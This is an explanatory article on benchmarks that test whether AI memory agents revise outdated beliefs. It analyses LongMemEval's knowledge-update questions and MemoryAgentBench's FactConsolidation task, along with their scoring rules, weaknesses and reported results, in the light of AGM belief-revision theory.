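# Memory benchmarks that require belief revision: conflict-resolution tests for AI agents

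## What separates a belief-revision test from a recall test

A belief-revision benchmark tests an AI agent's memory with questions it can answer correctly only by setting aside something it learned earlier. These benchmarks are for memory agents, which are language models that can store information from earlier interactions and use it later, such as a customer-service assistant that remembers last month's complaint or a coding assistant that keeps notes on a project.

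In a recall test, the more familiar kind of memory test, the history states the answer and never contradicts it, so the agent only has to find the statement. In a belief-revision test, the history also supports a wrong answer, usually because one fact has had two values. A later statement or event has replaced the superseded value, and the current value is the one that holds at the time the question asks about. An answer that gives the superseded value is stale.

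*STALE* (Chao et al., 2026), which tests changes that a user implies but never states, criticizes existing benchmarks for mostly measuring retrieval of fixed facts. Several newer benchmarks try to test belief revision. Their scores are hard to interpret because a correct answer may not show that the agent revised a belief, and a wrong one may not show that it failed to.

### Three ways to build a memory

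*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which gives an agent long texts piece by piece and then asks it questions about them. The paper sorts memory agents into three designs. The designs matter here because each revises beliefs at a different stage.

The simplest memory system keeps the whole history in the model's context window, which is the text the model can read at once. Context windows commonly hold from 128,000 to more than a million tokens (word-pieces), and when the window fills up, the oldest text drops out. Until then, the old statement and the new one both remain in the text unchanged, and the model has to choose between them when it answers.

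A second design uses retrieval. The system stores past text outside the model and gives the model only a few passages that match the question. It can find matches by shared keywords, by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), or by a graph built from the stored text. For a correct answer, the search must return the newer statement and the model must prefer it.

In the third design, the agent manages its own memory store. Hu and colleagues describe agents that work in loops, rephrasing a question, looking up information and updating their working memory. Such an agent can replace the old value as soon as the new one arrives, which removes the conflict before the question is asked. It can also miss the conflict or delete the wrong entry.

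Mem0, a company that sells memory for agents, used to have a model compare each new fact with the stored ones and then add, update or delete entries. In *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), Mem0 announced that it had dropped this step. Its new system is append-only, meaning that it adds entries but never changes or removes old ones. Mem0 explained that overwriting had sometimes erased information that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the company wants the agent to remember both cities, because "your old neighborhood" still means New York.

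### Pears, then peas

Hu and colleagues gave the following example when a reviewer asked for a simple motivating case. On day 1, a user tells her assistant that her favourite fruit is the pear. On day 15, she writes that she mistyped and actually loves peas. On day 30, she asks what her favourite fruit is, and the right answer is peas.

In the first version of their paper, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) defined conflict resolution as the ability to detect and resolve contradictions between what an agent already believes and what it has newly learned. They later renamed this skill selective forgetting but barely changed the definition. They distinguish it from retrieval in two ways.

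Retrieval alone cannot answer some of the questions in a belief-revision test. In the quoted dialogue, the second message corrects the first without using the word "pear", so an agent that fetches everything about pears may miss it. A search for "favourite fruit" can return both messages, but the model still has to decide which one to accept.

The other proposed difference is more doubtful: that retrieval preserves old messages, which stay relevant, while conflict resolution identifies and discards outdated information. Discarding is one way to build a memory, but the day 30 question doesn't require it. An append-only store that holds both messages can still produce "peas".

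An agent can set an old value aside in its answer without deleting it, so "set aside" is the safer phrase for what a revision test requires. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) built stores of real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and had two language models answer questions from the five best-matching statements. When the store kept every version of a fact, the models answered 55.8% and 61.1% of questions correctly. Adding the year of each statement to the prompt raised their scores to 95.9% and 95.7%, even though the old versions were still in the store and usually in the prompt.

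### Revision and update

The user in the example never preferred pears. She made a typing error, so the agent's belief was false from the start. If she had instead written on day 15 that she no longer preferred pears, the belief would have been true on day 1 and false two weeks later. Logicians distinguish these cases. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon define revision as taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and update as bringing a knowledge base into line with a world that has changed, as when a company raises Joe's salary by 5%.

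Hu and colleagues use one definition to cover both updates, such as the new political leader and new occupation they list, and revisions, such as the pear dialogue. The term "belief-revision test" is similarly loose and covers both.

The correct answer can depend on whether a user was correcting an earlier statement or her taste had changed. Suppose she says on day 1 that her favourite fruit is pears, later says it is peas, and on day 30 asks what it was on day 1. The answer is peas if she was correcting a mistake, but pears if her taste changed. An agent that overwrites the first statement will get the second case wrong.

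The same new sentence can also support different inferences, depending on what happened. Suppose an agent believes that a spare key is in either the kitchen drawer or the hall cupboard, and then learns that there is no key in the drawer. If someone only looked in the drawer, the key must be in the cupboard. If someone just emptied the drawer, the key may have been removed with everything else, so the agent should conclude nothing about the cupboard.

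### What the AGM theory would require of a test

The standard theory of revision is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out, the model represents an agent's beliefs as a set *K* of sentences, together with everything that follows from them logically. Revising *K* by a new sentence *p* yields a new set, *K* \* *p*. Three requirements on that new set bear on memory tests:

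- **Success.** The new sentence is in the new set: *p* ∈ *K* \* *p*.
- **Consistency.** If *p* does not contradict itself, neither does *K* \* *p*.
- **Minimal change.** The agent gives up beliefs only when it has to, and then as few as possible. In particular, if *K* does not already imply not-*p*, the agent just adds *p* and its consequences and drops nothing.

The usual method is the Levi identity, *K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*. The agent removes enough of *K* that what remains no longer implies not-*p*, then adds *p*. In the example, *p* is "her favourite fruit is peas". The belief about pears contradicts *p* only when combined with a second belief, that a person has one favourite. Common sense, not logic alone, settles which of the two to remove, which is one reason even a toy case takes some judgement.

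Each requirement needs a different kind of test item. Success can be tested with one question, such as "What is her favourite fruit?" Consistency needs at least two, because the answers have to agree. An agent that answers "peas" and then plans a birthday menu around "your favourite, pears" has failed, even though its first answer was right. Minimal change needs control items, which are questions whose answers should stay the same after the update. If the user also mentioned a nut allergy on day 1, the agent should still report it after her message about peas.

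Control items are easy to leave out, and an experiment with retracted evidence suggests that omitting them can hide many errors. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten open-weight models a simple selection task: choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. The models answered every initial question correctly. The researchers then withdrew the priority and asked again. When a different candidate had the highest score, the models were right 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, they were right only 46.7% of the time. Letting the models write brief reasoning before answering raised the second figure to 74.5%.

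If the test had included only cases where the answer should change, the only result would have been a score of 93.1%. The models may have made many of those correct switches because they tend to drop any answer whose support someone has just withdrawn. They had the whole conversation in front of them, so the percentages do not carry over to agents with long histories, but a test for those agents also needs cases where the answer should stay the same.

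Agents that edit their own store can violate minimal change by deleting facts they should have kept. Murshed reimplemented ERASE, a method in which a model checks the stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. When the smaller of two models made these decisions, the method deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement had not mentioned. For 13.3% of the facts, no version was left in the search results.

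AGM is not a ready-made marking scheme, though. Its success requirement says that revision must always accept the new information. The Encyclopedia calls this the most controversial of the basic requirements for revision, since an agent may reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the related criticism that AGM gives new input complete priority. It adds that the original theory doesn't constrain how one revision should depend on earlier ones, which matters for a fact that changes several times. Katsuno and Mendelzon also argued that the AGM requirements must be changed drastically before they can describe updates. Every benchmark therefore needs its own supersession rule for deciding which of two conflicting statements wins, and a rule that always favors the later one assumes the success requirement.

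### Why a recall score is not enough

The argument for making correctness depend on revision starts from the premise that deployed agents encounter facts that change, as when people move house, change jobs or correct their own typos. This premise is hard to dispute, but Hu and colleagues and Mem0 both support it with examples rather than counts, so how often such changes occur in ordinary use is still an open question.

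An append-only memory can pass a recall test almost by definition. If the answer appears once in the history and is never contradicted, a store that keeps everything will contain it, and a decent search will find it. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, Mem0's append-only system scored 98.6 out of 100 on questions about things a user had said within a single session.

A high recall score cannot predict what an agent will do after a fact changes. Two agents may do equally well on every uncontested fact but differ on the first contested one. In Murshed's measurements, a plain similarity search over a store that kept everything placed the current fact among its top five results for 98.5% of 468 questions, which would look excellent on a recall test. But for 53.0% of the questions, the top result was a superseded version.

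Suppose the store holds a statement that Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rides for TotalEnergies, and the question is which team he rides for now. Both statements name Sagan, and the question names neither team, so a similarity search can barely distinguish them.

Murshed also compared two stores that ranked the same statement first for all 468 questions. One had overwritten old versions, while the other kept them and returned them lower in the results. Without dates in the prompt, one model answered 98.3% of questions correctly from the first store and 32.7% from the second, and the other model answered 97.9% and 68.4%. Measuring only whether the search found the right statement could not have distinguished the two stores.

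Mem0's own results on BEAM, a benchmark with histories of up to ten million tokens, also suggest that a system's score on extracting information is a poor guide to its score on updated facts. Between one million and ten million tokens, Mem0's extraction score fell from 70.0 to 56.3, while its score on updated facts rose from 65.0 to 75.0. At one million tokens, it scored 35.7 on resolving contradictions, about half its extraction score.

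A high recall score is little evidence that an agent can revise its beliefs. A low score does predict trouble with revision, because an agent that never stored the new value cannot report it.

One of MemoryAgentBench's conference reviewers doubted that the skill deserved its own task, calling the task "boutique, somewhat fabricated". Hu and colleagues replied that any memory has finite capacity and so must discard outdated information. They added that natural histories of more than 100,000 tokens with exact labels for what to forget are very hard to construct, and that the task is solvable because a strong reasoning model did well on a short version. The area chair recommended acceptance but listed as an open concern whether the skill generalises beyond the synthetic setting.

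The point about natural data is fair, but the point about capacity is weaker than it sounds. Limited capacity is a reason for agents to delete things, and a test that marks only answers doesn't measure whether they did. The argument from recall scores is a better defence of the task, and it holds however much storage an agent has.

### Ten facts, five changes

In a hypothetical test, a user tells three agents ten facts about herself. Five of the facts later change once each, and she tells the agents about each change. A tester then asks each agent for the current value of all ten. One agent gives the first value it received, another picks at random among the versions it has stored, and the third always gives the newest entry, a policy programmers call last-write-wins.

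| Agent | Five unchanged facts | Five changed facts | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first value | 5 right | 0 right | 50% |
| Picks at random between versions | 5 right | 2.5 right on average | 75% on average |
| Trusts the latest | 5 right | 5 right | 100% |

All three agents get full marks on the unchanged facts, which amount to a recall test. The combined score separates them but overstates how well the first two revise. An agent that never revises still gets half the questions right, and one that tosses a coin gets three quarters. These scores rise as changes become rarer. If a share *c* of the facts has changed, the first agent scores 1 − *c* and the coin-tosser 1 − *c*/2, so with one changed fact in ten they score 90% and 95%. A large recall test with a few revision questions will therefore barely separate the agents. It makes more sense to report the changed facts separately,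 where the three agents score 0%, 50% and 100%.

Five changed facts are also too few to rule out lucky guessing. An agent that guesses by coin toss gets all five right once in 32 attempts on average, and at least four right about 19% of the time. With ten changed facts, its chance of a perfect score drops to one in 1,024.

It also helps to sort the wrong answers by type. Every mistake in the table is a stale answer. An agent that replied "I don't know" about the five changed facts would score the same 50% as the agent that never revises, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. For this reason, Murshed's scoring counts stale results separately from results about the wrong fact.

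The last-write-wins agent at the bottom of the table gets a perfect score without weighing any evidence, because the newest statement in this example is always true. If one of the five later statements had been a joke and the original value still held, this agent's score would drop to nine out of ten, and the score of the agent that never revises would rise to six.

### Behaviour and stored belief

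This scoring covers only the agent's answers, so it does not show what the agent has stored or how it got there. The coin-tosser can give a right answer without revising anything, and so can an agent that has no old value to revise. For example, an agent with a short context window may have lost the opening messages by the time the tester arrives. It gets all five changed facts right because it has only the later statements. On those items it looks the same as a perfect reviser. The unchanged facts distinguish the two, because the short-context agent gets none of them right.

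Asking the same question before and after the change is a more direct check. Park and colleagues did this with their retractions, so they could see that a model held the first answer before testing whether it would drop that answer. A model can also answer correctly from its training, without using memory. When Murshed gave the two models no stored statements, they still answered 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions correctly, as one would expect with facts about public figures.

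A wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the memory store missed a change. Graphiti, an open-source memory system, marks old entries as invalid when new ones contradict them. In Murshed's trial, it did so for 157 of 179 replaced facts. Its default search ignored the marks, and a model answering from the results was right 59.3% of the time. When the search put valid entries first, the figure was 89.3%. In most of these cases, the store had registered the change, and a later step caused the wrong answer. A system can also give the right answer without updating its store. *MoM* (short for "Memory of Memory", 2026) reports that Mem0's system changed the stored entry in only 8.6% of overrides, yet gave the current value for 30 to 45% of questions that rest on a single fact.

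It is not settled what counts as a memory agent's belief. It could be the entry in the store or the tendency to answer in a certain way. The Encyclopedia notes a similar gap in the theory. Following the philosopher Isaac Levi, the set *K* contains what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than it actually believes. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark of memory over changing data, judges systems by observable effect, including whether later changes carry through to the value needed to answer a question.

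That is probably enough for a user who wants the right answer today, but it is less reassuring for anyone who needs to know whether the old value will come back. In Murshed's comparison, when the prompt showed dates, one model gave 98.3% correct answers from the store that kept every version, the same as from the store that overwrote old versions. Without the dates, its accuracy with the store that kept every version fell to 32.7%.

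## LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was an early general memory benchmark to include revision questions. It has 500 questions, each with its own history of dated chats between a user and an assistant. The questions cover five abilities: finding a stated fact, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about time, tracking changes in the user's life, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. The histories come in two standard lengths, about 115,000 tokens (roughly 50 sessions) and about 1.5 million tokens (500 sessions).

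The questions about changes are called knowledge updates, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) counts 78 of them, or 16% of the total.

### Three restaurants, then four

Wu and colleagues wrote the questions from a list of 164 user attributes, such as bedtime, pets and job promotions. A language model invented a user's background for each attribute and proposed questions with answers. Human experts rejected or rewrote most of these, keeping about one in twenty. They then broke each answer into the statements that support it. For an update question, these typically give an earlier value and a later one.

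Two language models generated a separate chat session for each statement by talking to each other. The model playing the user had to reveal the statement in passing. For example, it might ask for help with car insurance instead of announcing a new car. People edited about 70% of these sessions. The researchers then placed the sessions among unrelated chats that were meant not to contradict them.

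The benchmark contains some errors. *Chronos* (Sen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asks how many projects the user has led. The reference answer is two, but the history mentions more than three. Wu and colleagues cleaned the histories again in September 2025 to prevent interference, so scores from before and after that date may not be strictly comparable.

One update question is "How many Korean restaurants have I tried in my city?" On August 11, 2023, the user mentions having tried three. On September 30, while asking for new recommendations, the user says the number is four. The reference answer is "four". Hindsight, a memory system whose developer publishes its answers to individual questions, replied that the total was four and added that the user had mentioned three in August. The judge marked this correct.

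*MutMem* (2026) counts the benchmark's 30 unanswerable questions separately and lists 72 updates, which implies that six of the 78 knowledge-update questions have no answer. One of them asks how many engineers the user led on becoming Software Engineer Manager, but the user had only mentioned becoming a Senior Software Engineer. Hindsight answered "5 engineers" and was marked wrong. It missed the question's false premise, which is a different failure from keeping an outdated belief.

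### What the judge accepts

LongMemEval uses GPT-4o to mark each answer right or wrong, with separate instructions for different types of question. For update questions, it must accept a response containing "some previous information along with an updated answer", provided that the updated answer is the required one. *HEAMS* (November 2026) reproduces this wording, so researchers still use the rule. When Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with those of human experts on 60 answers to update questions, the two agreed every time.

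The rule is reasonable, since an agent that answers "four, up from three in August" has identified the current value, and it would be odd to penalise it for also mentioning the old one. But the rule also lets append-only memories score as well as systems that overwrite old values, so a correct answer isn't evidence that anything in the store changed.

The rule is less clear when an agent mentions both numbers without choosing between them. The judge's first instruction, to accept any response that contains the correct answer, would favour a pass, but the proviso about the required answer would favour a fail.

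The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the old value, so it marks the stale answer "three" and "I don't know" as equally wrong. The official score therefore doesn't show how many of an agent's errors are stale answers.

Qin and Lu (2026) counted stale answers, those that give an outdated value, separately in *Memory of Memory*, the source of the MoM results in the previous section. They had another model extract the old and new values from the relevant sessions, which yielded two distinct values for 55 questions. Their system first answered 54 of the 78 update questions correctly, and 13 of its 24 errors were stale. They then added a step that compared the retrieved messages and, where two gave different values for the same fact, dropped the older one. Stale answers fell to six, but total errors rose to 27 because the step also removed some messages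 that the model needed. Accuracy alone would show only the slight decline, not the drop in stale answers.

### The contrast with LoCoMo

Papers on memory systems often report results on both LongMemEval and LoCoMo, a benchmark published by Maharana and colleagues in 2024. LoCoMo's conversations are between two people rather than a user and an assistant. Its questions cover single facts, chains of facts, dates and general knowledge, and some are designed to have no answer. *EvalMem* (2026) uses a version with 1,986 questions about ten conversations.

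None of these question types is about updates. Wu and colleagues, Sen and colleagues, and *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) all describe this as a gap in LoCoMo. *STALE*, which uses chats from LongMemEval as filler, marks LoCoMo as having neither changing states nor conflicts. LoCoMo's conversations run to as many as 35 sessions and may well contain some changes, but its questions aren't designed to test them, so it is essentially a recall test.

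LoCoMo asks many questions about each conversation, while LongMemEval supplies a separate history for every question (*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, 2026). Separate histories make it easier to keep the filler from contradicting the answer. But because the agent answers only one question about each history, LongMemEval can test only one of the three AGM requirements, success (accepting the new value), and not consistency or minimal change.

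### Retrieval or revision?

Researchers disagree about what LongMemEval measures. Hu and colleagues argue that most of its tasks can be recast as single-retrieval problems. They include a reworked version in the retrieval part of MemoryAgentBench. They mark the original as not covering selective forgetting, their name for conflict resolution. *CMI-Mem* (2026) calls that retrieval part "the cleanest test of pure retrieval fidelity". *Beyond Recall* (2026) describes every LongMemEval target as a fact that someone explicitly stated in the conversation.

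*STALE* classes LongMemEval in its comparison table as a test of changing states and explicit conflicts, but its text groups LongMemEval with LoCoMo as a test of recovering static observations.

Hu and colleagues are right about LongMemEval as a whole, because its overall score mostly measures skills other than belief revision. Qin and Lu had a model sort all 500 questions, and it found a replaced value in only 75. Another 92 required combining several values, and the remaining 333 required neither.

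*STALE*'s label is more accurate for the update questions. The restaurant history contains two plain statements about the same total, and a search for "Korean restaurants" could return either or both. An agent that finds only the August message will answer "three". The question fits the definition of a revision test with an explicit conflict, so marking the benchmark as having no such coverage is too harsh.

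Still, many of these questions require little revision. One asks where Rachel, "an old colleague from my previous company", currently works. According to Hindsight's record, the user's later message describes Rachel in those same words and adds that she is at TechCorp. An earlier spreadsheet lists her employer as "Old Company". A search that matches the wording of the question should find the right message without comparing dates.

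An agent could answer other questions correctly by picking the biggest number. Of nine answerable update questions in Hindsight's published results, seven concern a figure that had gone up, including H&M tops bought (three, then five), Instagram followers (500, then 600) and months of using a Fitbit (six, then nine). The nine are not a random sample, but an agent that always gave the highest figure it found would get all seven right. Including more figures that fall would catch this. Qin and Lu open their paper with one such figure, a runner's best 5 km time, which falls from 27:12 to 25:50.

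The agent may also answer correctly without seeing the old value. In Wu and colleagues' error analysis, GPT-4o answered 8% of all questions (40 of 500) correctly even though the search had missed some of the relevant messages. Most of these were update questions for which the search had found the new statement but not the old one, so this probably happened on at least a quarter of the update questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can't take shortcuts around correct memory recall. That is fair for recall, since the model did need the new statement, but in these cases it had no old value to revise.

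*ATANT v1.1* (2026) raises a different objection, that the update questions test whether one statement overrides another within a single prompt, not whether a fact replaces another across sessions. The objection applies when a tester pastes the whole history into the model's context window, as Wu and colleagues did in some of their experiments. However, they designed the benchmark so that a memory system receives the sessions one at a time and has to carry information forward.

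### From 2024 to a perfect score

In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people chat with two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, over three to six sessions and then ask a question in a new session. On knowledge-update questions, ChatGPT scored 83.3% with GPT-4o and 66.7% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Coze scored 20.8% with GPT-4o and 37.5% with GPT-3.5. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 24 questions.

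Most of Coze's errors across all the question types came from failing to record what the user had said, so its low scores don't necessarily mean that it failed to revise old beliefs. ChatGPT usually recorded the facts but often altered them later, when it compressed its notes. Qin and Lu describe a problem similar to Coze's in a question whose answer rises from $350,000 to $400,000. The user gives the new figure in an aside about looking forward to owning a home. A small model that was extracting facts for storage missed both figures, which left its system with no belief to revise, while a larger model caught both.

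By March 2026, Sen and colleagues had reached 100% on the update questions with their system, Chronos, running on Claude Opus 4.6. With the much older GPT-4o, Chronos scored 96.2% (75 out of 78). Other 2026 results are a little lower. *Cognis* reported 92.3% in April, and *MutMem* reported 93.1% (67 out of 72) in August.

Update scores for other systems vary widely. *MemReader* (2026) lists scores from 52.6% for the memory system MIRIX to 89.7% for Memobase. Scores also depend on the set-up. Zep, a third system, has 74.4% in that list but 83.3% in Sen and colleagues' comparison. Scores on the whole benchmark also vary with the system and set-up. Chronos reached 95.6% with Claude Opus 4.6, while *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports 58.0% and 65.6% for its own system, StateMem, using two other models.

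Update questions are also among the easier ones. In Sen and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o with the full history in its context window answered 78.2% of them correctly, compared with 60.2% across the whole benchmark. Qin and Lu's system, which used a small model, also did better on questions with a replaced value, answering 62.7% correctly, compared with 56.8% of questions that involved neither replacing a value nor combining several.

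*Cognis* attributes its result to replacing outdated facts in its store, which it calls a structural advantage. Chronos instead saves each mention of a fact as a separate dated event, and when a question arrives, the agent can retrieve all the mentions and choose the most recent. The two papers used different set-ups, so their scores can't show which design is better, but Chronos got a perfect score without overwriting old facts.

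The choice of model may matter as much as the memory. Sen and colleagues removed the dated events from Chronos, leaving only the original messages to search, and retested it on a sample of 116 questions. With GPT-4o, its update score fell from 94.4% to 55.6%. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell only from 100% to 94.4%, so the stronger model could usually work out the current value from the messages alone.

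An agent that chooses the most recent mention is applying a last-write-wins policy when it answers rather than when it stores the fact. This policy is enough for all nine answerable questions from Hindsight's results, because the later statement is correct in each.

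## FactConsolidation, the conflict-resolution task in MemoryAgentBench

LongMemEval's update questions require an agent to work out that it should trust the latest mention of a fact. FactConsolidation numbers every statement and includes an instruction to trust the higher-numbered one when two conflict. Even with this instruction, most of the agents that Hu and colleagues tested correctly answered fewer than half of the single-fact questions and almost none of the questions that chained several facts.

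The task is part of MemoryAgentBench, which tests four skills: accurate retrieval, learning a new task from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and conflict resolution. Hu and colleagues adapted most of the benchmark's 2,071 questions from older datasets, but built two datasets themselves. EventQA covers the order of events in novels, and FactConsolidation supplies all the conflict-resolution questions. FactConsolidation has only 200 questions at its main length, but they determine a quarter of the overall score, which is the average of the four skill scores.

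### Counterfactual facts

The conflicting facts come from *MQuAKE* (2023), a dataset for testing knowledge editing, which changes a single fact that a language model learned in training without retraining the whole model. Earlier tests mostly checked whether the model could repeat the edited fact, while *MQuAKE* tests whether the edit also changes other beliefs that depend on it. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister.

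*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and cover 37 relations such as employer and citizenship. Each case links two, three or four facts in a chain, and GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of a question about the end of the chain. In the 9,171 cases of the counterfactual part, at least one fact in each chain also has a false replacement. Researchers mostly use a subset of 3,000 cases, with 1,000 for each chain length.

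Hu and colleagues took pairs of true facts and false replacements and wrote each fact as a numbered sentence. In each pair, the false fact has the higher number. They joined the sentences in numerical order into histories of about 6,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 262,000 tokens. Each length has 100 single-hop and 100 multi-hop questions. Unlike in LongMemEval, a hundred questions share one history.

FactConsolidation's updated facts are false, so a model is very unlikely to have learned the answers in training, whereas Murshed's models could answer some questions about real changes from training alone. But the superseded value is true, and the model may well know it already, so a stale answer could come from training even if the memory system never stored the old statement.

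The agents receive the history in chunks. A simulated user presents each chunk as facts to memorise, and a simulated assistant agrees. Most agents get 512-token chunks, or about 520 chunks for the longest history. Mem0, Zep and two other systems get 4,096-token chunks because they are slow and expensive to run. On another of the benchmark's texts, Mem0 took three hours to build its memory from small chunks and 22 minutes from large ones. The difference in chunk size makes it harder to compare these systems with the rest.

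### Who created WALL-E?

The following illustration adapts an example from *MQuAKE* to FactConsolidation's format, with made-up wording and serial numbers. In reality, Andrew Stanton created the film character WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based in Emeryville, California. The edits change WALL-E's creator to James Watt, the steam-engine pioneer, and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing.

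| Serial number | Statement |
|---|---|
| 14 | The creator of WALL-E is Andrew Stanton. |
| 203 | The employer of Andrew Stanton is Pixar. |
| 377 | The headquarters of Pixar is in Emeryville. |
| 590 | The employer of James Watt is the University of Glasgow. |
| 861 | The headquarters of the University of Glasgow is in Glasgow. |
| 1,045 | The creator of WALL-E is James Watt. |
| 1,322 | The headquarters of the University of Glasgow is in Beijing. |

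A single-hop question would be "Who is the creator of WALL-E?" The creator is Andrew Stanton in statement 14 and James Watt in statement 1,045. The statement with the larger number takes precedence, so the correct answer is James Watt, and "Andrew Stanton" counts as outdated even though it is true in reality.

A multi-hop question would be "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator?" The agent first has to choose Watt over Stanton. It then finds Watt's employer in statement 590, which no other statement contradicts. Finally, it has to choose Beijing over Glasgow because the statement for Beijing has the larger number. An agent that gets the creator wrong will probably answer "Emeryville", while one that gets only the last step wrong will answer "Glasgow".

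The multi-hop questions are closer to testing revision in the AGM sense than LongMemEval's questions are, because an agent that accepts a new creator for WALL-E should also change its answer about the headquarters. An agent that can repeat the new fact but can't draw this conclusion has revised only some of its beliefs.

### The prompt and the marking

The question prompt instructs the agent to act as a knowledge management system. It states that every fact begins with a serial number, that newer facts have larger numbers, and that the agent should settle conflicts "by finding the newest fact". The agent must answer very briefly, using only the facts it has memorised "rather than the real facts in real world".

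This is an explicit last-write-wins instruction. The agent doesn't have to judge which statement has better support, and doing so would usually mislead it, because the later statement is the false one. James Watt died in 1819, so a sensible assistant would question statement 1,045 in ordinary use. A model that is good at spotting implausible claims may therefore be at a disadvantage on this task. Unlike these updates, corrections from real users presumably tend to make a record more accurate.

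The agent gets the full rule for resolving conflicts only with the question. While it is memorising, it learns only that the questions will depend on the order of the facts. A system that edits its memory as text arrives therefore has to guess which of the conflicting statements to keep. If it rewrites the sentences without their numbers, it can't apply the rule later.

A response is automatically marked correct if it contains the reference answer word for word, so both "James Watt" and "It was James Watt" pass. Responses can be at most ten tokens long, which leaves little room for hedging, although "Andrew Stanton, then James Watt" would probably fit and pass. The dataset includes the old value of every edited fact, so outdated answers would be easy to count, but Hu and colleagues report only the share of correct answers.

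### Scores at 262,000 tokens

The table shows results on the longest history beside two retrieval scores from the same benchmark. The retrieval average covers questions about documents, LongMemEval's chats and the events of novels. The next column gives the score for one part of that average, the questions that need information from several documents. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Model release date | Retrieval average | Several documents | FactConsolidation, single-hop | FactConsolidation, multi-hop |
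|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, full history | August 2025 | 74.4 | 71 | 78 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, most recent 128K tokens | May 2024 | 58.1 | 51 | 60 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, full history | April 2025 | 71.8 | 66 | 36 | 5 |
| HippoRAG-v2 with GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 65.1 | 66 | 54 | 5 |
| BM25 with GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 60.5 | 56 | 48 | 3 |
| MIRIX with GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 63.0 | 75 | 20 | 3 |
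| Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 32.6 | 32 | 18 | 2 |
| Zep with GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 37.5 | 25 | 7 | 3 |

BM25 is a keyword-search formula from the 1990s, and HippoRAG-v2 searches a graph that it builds from the text.

Good retrieval doesn't guarantee a good score on FactConsolidation. MIRIX has MemoryAgentBench's best result on questions that need several documents, but it answered only a fifth of the single-hop conflict questions correctly. GPT-4.1-mini scores much higher than GPT-4o on retrieval but much lower on single-hop conflicts.

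These comparisons are indirect, because the retrieval tasks use documents, chats and novels, while FactConsolidation uses a dense list of one-line facts. A better control would be questions about facts in the same list that have only one value. Hu and colleagues report no such score, so it is unclear how many of Mem0's 82 single-hop errors came from failing to find the newer statement and how many from failing to choose it. In the first version of their paper, they attributed Mem0's weak results across the benchmark partly to the way it extracts selected facts and discards much of the rest, which hurts most when the text is dense with information. An error caused this way would be a storage failure, because the agent would not have the newer fact to adopt.

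A second problem is that scores near 50% on single-hop questions could come from guessing. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, note that the task usually offers just two values for a fact, the original and one replacement. An agent that found both statements and picked one at random would therefore get about half the questions right. BM25 scored 48% and HippoRAG-v2 scored 54%. GPT-4o scored 60%, but with 100 questions the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even this score is barely distinguishable from guessing. These agents may not have been guessing, since an agent that found the new statement only 60% of the time and always followed the rule would get a similar score. Of the agents in the table, only GPT-5-mini scored clearly above 50%.

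The small number of questions also makes close rankings unreliable. BM25 scored 56% on single-hop questions in the first version of the paper and 48% in the published one, an 8-point drop that is larger than the gap between BM25 and HippoRAG-v2.

Giving the same model less to read made a larger difference. GPT-4.1-mini answered 36% of single-hop questions correctly with the full history in its context window, but 51% with only the ten best-matching chunks retrieved by BM25, about 2% of the text. This suggests that the length of the history was part of the difficulty.

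These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Scores also depend on how a system uses a model. Reddy and Challaram later reached 93% on single-hop and 41% on multi-hop questions with GPT-4o at the same length.

### What longer histories do

To check that the task was solvable, Hu and colleagues gave shorter histories to o4-mini, a model from April 2025 that reasons before it answers. With a 6,000-token history, it answered every single-hop question and 80% of the multi-hop questions correctly. With 32,000 tokens, its scores fell to 61% on single-hop questions and 14% on multi-hop questions. GPT-4o's single-hop score fell only from 92% to 88%, but its multi-hop score fell from 28% to 10%.

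A history of 32,000 tokens fits easily into either model's context window, so both models still had every statement, including the new facts, when they answered. Their errors must have come from searching the text, comparing the statements or combining them, rather than from failing to keep the update.

At 262,000 tokens, some agents did lose statements. GPT-4o received only the most recent 128,000 tokens, just under half of the history. Its single-hop score fell from 85% at 64,000 tokens to 60% at 262,000.

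Dropping old text can also make a question easier. If the two statements in each pair were at random positions, with the new one always later, GPT-4o's window would contain only the new statement for about half of the pairs, both for about 24%, and neither for about 26%. About half of the single-hop questions would then test only recall. Hu and colleagues don't report how far apart the statements are, so the real shares may be different. But if the two statements were always side by side, only about 49% of the pairs would remain in the window. GPT-4o's score is higher than that, which suggests that many are far apart.

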